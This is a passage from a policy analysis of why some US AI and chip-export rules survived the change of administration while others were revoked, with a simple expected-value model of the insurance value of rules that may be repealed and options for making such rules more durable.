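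Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the next Congress passed the act and the president signed it in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, when the next president takes office.

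## Why some of these rules lasted and others did not

The Trump administration ended compute reporting and the diffusion rule, which it inherited from Biden, but kept the chip controls on China and the government's model-testing institute, which it also inherited. Four things might explain the difference: weak legal form, late timing, a lack of organised beneficiaries, and association with one party. Five cases are too few for statistical analysis, but research on how long executive orders, agencies and programmes usually last gives some idea of what to expect.

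### The five cases side by side

The table uses the testing institute CAISI to represent federal oversight of frontier models, because no new president has taken office since Trump issued Order 14409. It uses California's SB 53 to represent the statutes with compute thresholds.

| | Compute reporting | Diffusion rule | Chip controls on China | CAISI | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Executive order, using the Defense Production Act (DPA) | Interim final export rule | Interim final export rules | Decision by Commerce, voluntary agreements | State statute |
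| Age when power changed hands | Nearly 15 months | One week | 27 months | Nearly 15 months | No change yet |
| Had duties taken effect? | One survey; quarterly reports had not begun | Main restrictions had not | Yes | Testing agreements were in place | Yes, in January 2026 |
| Who bore the cost | A few developers and cluster owners | Chip makers, cloud companies, middle-group countries | Chip makers, Chinese buyers | Taxpayers, participating developers | Frontier developers |
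| Who would have lost from repeal | No organised group | Companies that had prepared for it | Officials and politicians competing with China | Agencies and developers that use the tests | Legislators, employees who report dangers |
| Stated purpose | National defence, safe AI | Keeping advanced AI from hostile states | Slowing China's military | AI safety; later, standards and security | Transparency about catastrophic risk |
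| Legal survival | Revoked | Never enforced, then mostly repealed | In force on changing terms | Renamed and kept | In force |
| Operating continuity | Ended after one survey | Never operated | Licensing continued | Testing expanded | In its first year |
| Technical currency | Would now miss some frontier models | Adjustments never came into use | BIS has revised them repeatedly | Does not depend on a threshold | Misses some frontier models |
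| Recoverability | New survey in about three months, if the DPA is in force | Text quickly, exported chips not at all | Terms within days, exported chips not at all | Not removed; staff would be slow to replace | Not removed; would need a new law |

Measures that were already operating when Trump took office were more likely to last. CAISI was testing models and BIS was licensing chips, while the quarterly compute reports and the diffusion rule's main restrictions had yet to begin. The cost of a measure does not predict whether it lasted. The compute reports would have cost each company very little, and Trump ended them on his first day, while the China controls have cost Nvidia far more and are still law.

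### How long orders, agencies and programmes usually last

Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, examined nearly 6,500 executive orders from 1937 to January 2021 and found that presidents had left 74 percent of them in place. An order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and that chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher under an opposing president.

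Their study builds on Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), which applied survival analysis, a method for estimating how the risk of an event changes over time, to executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Thrower theorized that how long an order lasts depends on both how the president made it and the later political climate. According to *Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, Knowt's study notes on the article, the risk of revocation is 20 percent lower for orders from periods of divided government and 30 percent lower for orders with statutory authority. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower suggests that conflict between the branches produces better orders with wider support.

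These percentages may be unreliable. When Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in the data and reran the analysis, they could make most of the effects positive, negative or statistically insignificant by changing the control variables. The effect of disagreement between the president who signed an order and the one who inherited it was the most robust.

Their own model makes it possible to estimate the risk for an order like 14110. Biden signed it under divided government, and his successor was an opponent whose party controlled both houses of Congress. The simplest version of the model, without control variables, adds a baseline, a term for each of these circumstances and a term for the combination:

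−2.395 + 0.518 + 1.455 − 0.979 = −1.401

This is the logarithm of the odds. It converts to a probability of about 20 percent that such an order would not survive the next term, based on the historical record alone.

Federal agencies are less durable than their reputation suggests. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) used the government's own manual to trace 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 percent) had been terminated. (The article gives the share as 62 percent, but *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly gives the correct figure.) Lewis estimated that an opposing president raised an agency's risk of termination by about 67 percent, and that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the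 White House and Congress.

CAISI had all three disadvantages in 2025. Multiplying Lewis's estimates together puts its risk of termination at nearly seven times that of a statutory agency with a friendly president and a divided government. But the average agency in his data had only about a 4 percent chance of termination in any year, so even a high-risk agency could easily last two years. CAISI may also be too small to have counted as an agency in his study, and he would not have counted a change of name alone as a termination.

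*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003. It found that restructuring and termination were common, especially when the partisan make-up of Congress was very different from when the programme was created. Citing this study in an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing fundamentally or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would do so within ten years.

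Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) uses case studies to explain why some reforms unravel. A reform tends to last if people invest in the new arrangements and its opponents lose their old means of fighting it. After Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, airlines rebuilt their networks to suit the new market, and Congress closed the board that had controlled fares and routes. The tax reform of 1986 removed many loopholes, but lobbyists and congressional committees still had as much reason as before to create new ones, and they did so over the following years.

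### Were the two reversals surprising?

A 20 percent risk would make the end of Order 14110 mildly surprising, but by inauguration day a forecast based on the rates since 1937 would have badly underestimated the danger. The Republican platform had promised six months earlier to repeal the order, and Trump was cancelling Biden's orders in unusual numbers. According to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's when he took office in 2017. In January 2025 Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda with one signature.

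None of these studies gives a rate for an export rule that is one week old. BIS issued its rule at the end of an administration, when agencies usually hurry to regulate. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* found that agencies published about 2.5 times as many regulations in the last 120 days of the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations as in the same period of other years. Dudley cites a longer study by Jay Cochran, going back to Franklin Roosevelt, that found regulatory activity rose by only 17 percent. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but both show an increase.

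Finalizing the AI diffusion rule gave it little of the usual protection, because BIS could withdraw an export rule without taking comments and had postponed the main restrictions until May. The new administration predictably dropped those restrictions, though the formal repeal oddly took another 18 months.

The historical rates also do not measure whether a policy works. A study that counted only formal repeals would treat the diffusion rule as in effect until November 2026, although BIS never enforced its main restrictions. Some revocations also change nothing. In 1986, a single order by Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 earlier orders, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. These made up about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data.

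### Four comparisons

A factor that two measures shared cannot by itself explain why one ended and the other did not, so the most useful comparisons are between measures that had a lot in common.

| Ended | Kept | Legal form | Age | Issued under | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule | Chip controls on China | Same | Different | Biden for both | Different |
| Compute reporting | CAISI | Both executive action | Same | Biden for both | Probably different |
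| The diffusion rule's caps and control on weights | Its worldwide reach over foreign-made chips | Same | Same | Biden for both | Different |
| Order 14110, including reports on foreign customers' training runs | Order 13984 on identity checks for foreign cloud customers | Same | Different | Biden; Trump | Similar |

SB 53 is missing because it has not faced a change of government. Order 14409 is missing for the same reason.

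### Weak legal form

Legal form made both reversals easy, because neither needed a vote in Congress or a round of public comment.

BIS could have dropped the China controls as easily as the diffusion rule, since both rest on the same statute, and CAISI had no more legal protection than compute reporting. Legal form therefore explains how quickly a hostile administration can remove a measure, but not why it removes one and keeps another.

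The statutes are weaker evidence for this explanation than they seem. Newsom signed SB 53 and is still governor, so the law has not yet faced a successor who opposes it. In Europe, the same institutions that passed the AI Act later postponed part of it. Being a statute did help SB 53 when Trump tried to override state AI laws by executive order.

### Late timing

Biden's officials knew that late rules were vulnerable. Revesz (2025), who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, describes in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* an "April push" to publish priority rules earlier in the president's last year, partly to protect them from repeal by the next Congress. BIS issued the diffusion rule about nine months after that April.

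If BIS had issued the diffusion rule in April 2024 with the same four-month delay, the main restrictions would have begun in August. By January 2025, BIS would have received five months of licence applications and approved some data-centre operators, which would have had an interest in keeping their status. To drop the rule, Trump's officials would have had to lift restrictions that companies were already obeying. However, Nvidia and the governments of the middle-group countries would have experienced the limits during those months and might have fought harder against them.

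Age does not reliably protect a rule. Noll and Revesz (2019) found that the first Trump administration targeted significant regulations from as far back as 2015. Compute reporting and CAISI also began within days of each other in 2023, so age cannot explain why only CAISI survived.

It may matter more whether a measure has had effects that are hard to undo. Lowande and Poznansky distinguish between orders that directly use government assets, for example by selling land or deploying personnel, and orders that set rules somebody has to keep enforcing. Presidents later revoked 21 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. Compute reporting was the second kind, and it had produced a file of survey answers but nothing that had to be dismantled when it ended.

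For export controls, the same reasoning suggests that repeal has the more lasting effects. Exported chips do not come back, so the physical effects of dropping the diffusion rule may outlast the next president's policy. The rule itself left almost no physical effects.

### No organised beneficiaries

Compute reporting had few opponents with much at stake, but hardly anyone would have missed it. Its main benefit, early warning of a danger that might never come, would have gone to the public as a whole. The companies that answered the survey had nothing obvious to gain from answering another. A president who wanted to show that he was cutting Biden's rules could remove this one with almost no political risk.

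The diffusion rule had more opponents, including Nvidia, than defenders. The China controls also hurt Nvidia, but members of both parties in Congress defended them. The 42 to 2 committee vote for a bill to restrict chip exports suggests that this support was broad.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the repeal of November 2026, because it treated different parts of one rule differently. The same agency had issued all its provisions on the same day under the same statute. But the main parts that lasted, the reach over foreign-made chips and the exception for developing and manufacturing chips, were useful to the administration's China policy or to the industry. (The comparison is not perfect, since companies could use the exception from the start, whereas the caps never took effect.)

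A problem with this explanation is that any rule that survives has beneficiaries who are easy to find afterward. CAISI's tests were useful to security agencies, and developers may have preferred one federal contact to several, but it is hard to know whether either group's wishes decided the outcome. The explanation is more convincing for the China controls, because their supporters voted and spoke in public.

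People can help a rule survive without caring about the rule itself. The Republican governors who opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws had their own states' power to legislate at stake, whatever they thought of compute thresholds. Their victory left room for Newsom to sign SB 53 three months later.

### Association with one party

Order 14110 was a partisan target. Partisanship would also explain what happened to the two orders on foreign cloud customers. Trump's Order 13984 is still in force, while Biden's Order 14110, which added reports on training runs, has been revoked. The rules under both orders were never made final, so Trump's order survived without having achieved much more than Biden's.

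Still, the Trump administration did not simply remove whatever Biden left behind. It kept the China controls and the testing institute, both of which began under Biden. It replaced his 2024 memorandum on federal agencies' own use of AI and dropped some of the duties, but Gaikwad and colleagues record that the new version kept human oversight and the right of appeal.

A measure seems to lose its association with a party if the new administration can use it for its own purposes. CAISI needed little more than a new name and emphasis. The China controls needed even less change, because Trump had signed the statute behind them.

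Partisanship probably explains why Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day instead of reviewing it first, but not why compute reporting did not return in 2026. By then the administration was worried about frontier models and issued its own order on them. Trump could have included a reporting duty under his own name, but he chose voluntary testing. A better explanation is that no one had both an interest in compute reports and influence over the White House, though Trump's fear of slowing American companies in the race with China also played a part.

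The comparisons best support the explanation that rules lasted when they had strong defenders. Weak legal form allowed both reversals, and late timing made the diffusion rule particularly easy to abandon. But the effects of defenders and purpose are hard to separate, because the measures with the strongest support also served rivalry with China or national security. A safety rule with equally strong support would make it possible to separate them, but none of the five cases provides one at the federal level.

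### Limits of the comparison

All the federal evidence comes from one change of president in one country, which is too little to show how often rules like these would survive. Trump was returning to office after four years and cancelled his predecessor's policies on an unusual scale. Another Republican might have kept Order 14110 while reviewing it, and a Democrat who succeeded Biden would probably have let BIS finish the reporting rule.

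The five cases are also not independent, so counting them as separate tests would exaggerate the evidence. BIS ran the survey, wrote the diffusion rule and administered the China controls, so the same few appointees influenced several outcomes. Keeping the China controls made the diffusion rule easier to drop, since the administration could still say it was restricting China. The federal retreat probably gave California more reason to pass SB 53.

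The evidence from these reversals is limited mainly because both came before the permanent duties began. They are good evidence that a new president can easily stop a system that is still being built, but much weaker evidence about a system with trained staff, several years of data and companies that already report routinely.

The closest American example of such a system is the inventories that federal agencies must keep of their own AI, which have survived two changes of president. But agencies cannot lobby against this requirement as freely as companies can.

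## What a rule that may be repealed is worth as insurance

A new president can easily stop a rule that is not yet fully implemented, so a government that adopts one should allow for the chance that it will be gone when the danger comes. The calculation below illustrates how much this lowers the rule's value, using hypothetical figures because nobody knows the real ones.

### The basic calculation

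Five quantities matter:

- P, the chance that the danger arrives
- S, the chance that the rule still stands when it does
- q, the chance that the government could build the rule in time if it did not have it
- B, the benefit of having the rule when the danger arrives
- C, the cost of keeping the rule until then.

A government that never adopts the rule may still manage to build it when the danger arrives, so its expected benefit is P × q × B. A government that adopts the rule now gets the benefit if the rule survives. If the rule does not survive, the government still has the chance q of rebuilding it. Its expected benefit is therefore P × [S + (1 − S) × q] × B. Subtracting the first figure from the second, and then the cost, gives the gain from adopting the rule:

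P × S × (1 − q) × B − C

Suppose the danger has a 10 percent chance of arriving (P = 0.1), the government has a 40 percent chance of building the rule in time (q = 0.4), and the rule has an even chance of lasting (S = 0.5). The gain before costs is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × B, or 3 percent of B. If the rule is certain to last (S = 1), the gain is 6 percent of B. An even chance of repeal therefore halves the rule's insurance value.

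Whether half is enough depends on the cost. BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that quarterly compute reports would take companies 5,000 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year, or $8 million over eight years. If the rule has even odds of survival, B would have to exceed $8 million ÷ 0.03, or about $270 million, to justify that cost. If the rule is permanent, B would have to exceed about $130 million. Reports that prevented just over a quarter of the damage from one $1 billion incident, SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, would be worth the cost in either case.

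Suppose a worldwide licensing system for chips costs companies $10 billion over the same period. To justify that cost, B would have to exceed about $170 billion if the rule were permanent and about $330 billion if it had even odds of surviving. The risk of repeal can therefore decide whether an expensive rule is worth adopting, but it is a weak reason to reject a cheap one.

Sources disagree about how burdensome compute reports would be. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the burden as about five companies each sending BIS one email every few months. This leaves out the detailed questions that BIS would have sent in reply. In *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), the technology trade association CCIA objected that quarterly reports would overload both the companies and BIS. It asked for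 reports once or twice a year, and 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. But even if the true cost were five times what BIS estimated, B would have to be only about $1.3 billion.

The benefit, B, is harder to estimate than the cost. If officials cannot act on the reports, as may have happened with the 2024 survey, B is small however long the rule lasts.

### Where the formula is too simple

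Companies stop paying for a rule when a president repeals it. If the danger comes after eight years, and there is an even chance of repeal after four, the expected cost is 75 percent of C. The benefit needed to justify compute reports then falls from about $270 million to $200 million. However, companies cannot recover what they have already spent on preparation, as those that invested early in meeting the diffusion rule's security conditions found out.

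A rule's survival is worth more than the formula suggests, because records can be lost when a rule lapses. From 2007, for example, a federal programme called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk chemical plants to write security plans, accept inspections and have their staff checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023, so officials could no longer collect inspection data. When GAO auditors asked for the older data for *Chemical Security* (2026), the agency in charge no longer kept them in a readily accessible form.

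That agency, CISA, had been vetting about 9,000 names a month. It estimated that in the first four months after the lapse, plants had to decide whether to give about 36,000 employees access without vetting them first. A revived programme could vet those people later, but it could not undo access they had already been given. If half of B depends on unbroken records that nobody can reconstruct, q is zero for that half, and the gain in the example rises from 3 to 4 percent of B.

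The formula also treats S and q as independent, but a government that dislikes a rule is more likely to repeal it and less likely to rebuild it. Suppose a friendly government and a hostile one are equally likely to be in office when the danger arrives. The friendly one has an 80 percent chance of building the rule in time and the hostile one has none, so q still averages 0.4. A rule that survives only under the friendly government adds 1 percent of B, because that government could probably have built it anyway. Making the rule survive under the hostile government too adds another 5 percent of B, but only if that government would use the reports in an emergency.

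The second Trump administration offers some evidence that a hostile government can change its mind. After ending compute reporting, it later planned a system for labs to report incidents, and by then it might have found a register of clusters useful.

A crisis can raise q by making everyone more willing to act. If q rises to 0.8, the gain falls to 1 percent of B. But governments must also be able to act. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 ways in which they could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett rates four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. A crisis could plausibly change those. Barnett rates another six as difficult to reverse, such as losing track of existing chips, and the other five as almost impossible, including better algorithms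 and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

Barnett adds that there may be no clear signal to act on before it is too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. A government that relies on a high q is therefore assuming that the crisis will be visible and will leave enough time to act.

Finally, a lapsed rule can leave behind drafts and trained people. Let R be the chance of rebuilding a lapsed rule in time, as opposed to building one from nothing. The gain becomes:

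P × [S × (1 − q) + (1 − S) × (R − q)] × B − C

If R is 0.5 and q is 0.4, the gain before costs is 3.5 percent of B instead of 3 percent. R could also be lower than q, because companies that wasted money on the first version may be slower to prepare for the second. If R is 0.3, the gain is 2.5 percent of B.

The chemical programme shows how long trained staff may remain after a rule lapses. Just after the lapse, Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that roughly 100 inspectors were still at work but had moved to a voluntary programme. One of them, a union official, was not sure they would all keep their jobs if Congress took more than a few months to renew the law. CISA still had 214 people working on chemical security in the 2024 fiscal year, but 52 a year later, after the staff reductions of 2025. The expertise outlasted the rule by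 at least a year, and most of it was then lost for reasons other than the lapse.

### What the option is for

Defenders of compute governance often describe it as an option that a government holds now so that it can choose later, but they disagree about what it should choose. Barnett wants governments to be able to prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and to verify that rival countries have stopped too. This would require moving all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls a similar design a "Compute Pause Button" and recommends that governments, labs and chipmakers start planning it now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats a halt as dependent on governments' ability to monitor compute. It examines how long a country that broke an agreement would need to build a secret data centre, since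 inspectors would have to detect it within that time.

Winter and Bullock want a much broader option and think a treaty against frontier development would be bad policy. They think AI might change the world within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but that nobody can predict which rules it will need. They therefore want governments to avoid strict rules for now and spend almost without limit on the information, staff and legal powers to regulate well later. They would accept a 95 percent chance that the money spent on a particular measure is wasted.

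If B is large enough, this argument justifies any measure that might help, so it gives no basis for choosing between a survey and a new agency. A large B would also magnify a small chance that a measure does harm. Winter and Bullock partly avoid these problems by counting harm to innovation against a measure, and by recommending only measures they expect to do little such harm.

How much each rule is worth depends on what the option is for. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training runs is less useful to a government that is content with legal liability or reports from companies. A quarterly questionnaire would do little to verify an international halt. A register of large clusters would help with both, which is a good reason to prefer it to a report on each model.

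People who doubt the danger could also consistently support compute reports while rejecting worldwide chip rationing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people and organisations will remain mostly in control of AI, which implies a lower P for disasters that come from losing control. But it also makes reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy. If B were $10 billion and the reports had an expected cost of $6 million, they would be worth having at any P above 0.2 percent.

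### Objections to making rules last

Durable rules also preserve mistakes, and a harmful rule does more harm the longer it lasts. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to regulate home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. This objection is much stronger against restrictions than against reports, because a badly designed limit on exports can lose a market permanently. A badly designed report wastes some staff time, though it can also do harm if it leads officials to watch the wrong companies.

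Winter and Bullock also warn that regulation tends to be harder to change than people expect, which is one of their reasons for not committing to strict rules early. The two federal reversals are evidence against this warning, though it probably applies better to statutes.

A related objection is that flexibility is valuable when technology changes quickly. A permanent law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would always miss capable models that need less compute, like most of those Anthropic released in 2026. But a legislature can make the duty to report permanent and still allow the threshold to change.

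A standing power can also be abused. Winter and Bullock discuss the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They note that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency, for example to force a company to change a dangerous model. But because of the risk of abuse, they do not recommend expanding emergency laws like the Defense Production Act.

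Reporting gives officials less power over companies than licensing does, though information on every lab's clusters and security could help an administration decide which labs to pressure. But a lack of standing rules also gives companies little protection, as the June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed. A statute specifying when and how officials could act might have restrained them.

The most basic objection to making a rule hard to repeal is that repeal after an election is democracy working as it should. The Republican platform promised to repeal Order 14110, and the party won. Anyone who protects a rule from the next election's winners should expect those winners to protect their own rules in the same way.

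But voters do not decide every lapse. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the chemical security programme for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). An attempt to bring the bill up in the Senate failed on 26 July 2023, and the programme expired two days later. Some ways of preserving protection, such as keeping the old records in usable form, also do not bind a successor.

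### Making rules last longer or return faster

The total protection a government has is P × [S + (1 − S) × q] × B, so it can improve its position by raising either S or q. With P still at 0.1, the results as a share of B, before costs, are:

| | No rule | Rule with even odds of lasting | Rule certain to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.4 | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| q = 0.7 | 7% | 8.5% | 10% |

Raising q from 0.4 to 0.7 without adopting a rule gives as much protection as adopting a rule with a 50% chance of lasting, so preparation is attractive when a rule has little political support.

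An expiry date can remove much of the benefit of putting a duty in a federal statute. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. The difficulty of passing bills protects a permanent statute from repeal, but it threatens a statute that Congress has to renew, such as the chemical security law or the Defense Production Act. A reporting statute should therefore have a regular review but no expiry date.

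Winter and Bullock also propose writing CAISI, the federal testing institute, into law and giving it more money. They say its British counterpart gets roughly ten times as much. Funding is necessary, but authorised positions can go unfilled. GAO found that between 2024 and 2025, CISA's authorised chemical security positions fell only from 224 to 207, while the number of people working in them fell by three-quarters.

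A low price also does not guarantee that a lapsed programme will return. Vetting chemical workers cost about $500,000 a year and covered about 500,000 people. CISA considers the lack of vetting a significant risk. Yet three years after the lapse, the programme had not returned, and the Department of Homeland Security did not agree with GAO's recommendation to create a voluntary version. No attack has forced the government to reconsider, so this case is evidence about q only in the absence of a crisis.

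**State law.** California's SB 53 has survived federal attempts to override state AI laws, so state law probably raises S. But Winter and Bullock argue that states generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports securely, and that state law is better suited to requiring companies to publish information. They favor keeping such laws until Congress passes a federal replacement. If Congress overrode state laws first, it probably wouldn't reverse that decision or fill the gap soon.

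**Contracts and permits.** The Pentagon already makes cybersecurity standards a condition of some contracts, and Winter and Bullock suggest doing the same for the security of AI labs. This could work quickly because many large developers want government business. It would not reach labs that don't want such business, and a president can often change the requirements for contractors, as presidents have repeatedly done with the notice about union membership. A state could also require data centres to declare their computing power to get a building permit. This would cover clusters before anyone trains a model on them, but it is untested in the five cases.

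**International commitments.** An agreement to exchange information gives a government something to lose if it stops reporting. Barnett suggests that the United States and China could tell each other where their large data centres are. He cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but he thinks leaders are unlikely to accept comparable inspections for AI today. Treaties can also end, as when the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. For now, developing verification technology may be a more realistic way to raise q. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes this, along with diplomacy to keep international cooperation possible.

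No president can revoke a reporting standard that companies set for themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company allocates its compute, how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI agents. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log everything it runs on its chips and publish a summary. They concede that the basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

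The company still controls what outsiders learn. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That worry is legitimate, and it is also a reason for companies to report to a government, which could keep the evidence confidential. A voluntary system also misses companies that refuse to join.

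A fixed compute threshold can become too low or too high. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. But CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. This is a reason to lower the threshold if last year's abilities are still dangerous.

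Measuring cost instead of compute does not solve the problem. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading reasoning model. Winter and Bullock use this case to argue that an agency should define which models a law covers, since it can act faster than a legislature. However, a hostile agency could use the same power to raise the threshold until it covered nobody. A legislature could prevent this by letting the agency lower the threshold freely but requiring legislative approval to raise it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter and adding other measures over time. This would also make a single wrong number less damaging.

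BIS's 2024 proposed rule is a nearly complete draft. An official could update it in advance by replacing the citation of Order 14110, lowering the threshold and correcting the reporting timetable, which gave late notice of hurried training runs. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Either measure would cost much less than a standing rule, and a new president would have little reason to abolish it.

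The government could go further and adopt a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test. Winter and Bullock list such conditional rules among the ways to keep regulation flexible. They cost companies almost nothing until the trigger occurs, but somebody has to notice that it has. If a lab first reaches the dangerous ability in a model it has not released, the government may not find out in time, so a conditional rule works best alongside a reporting duty already in force.
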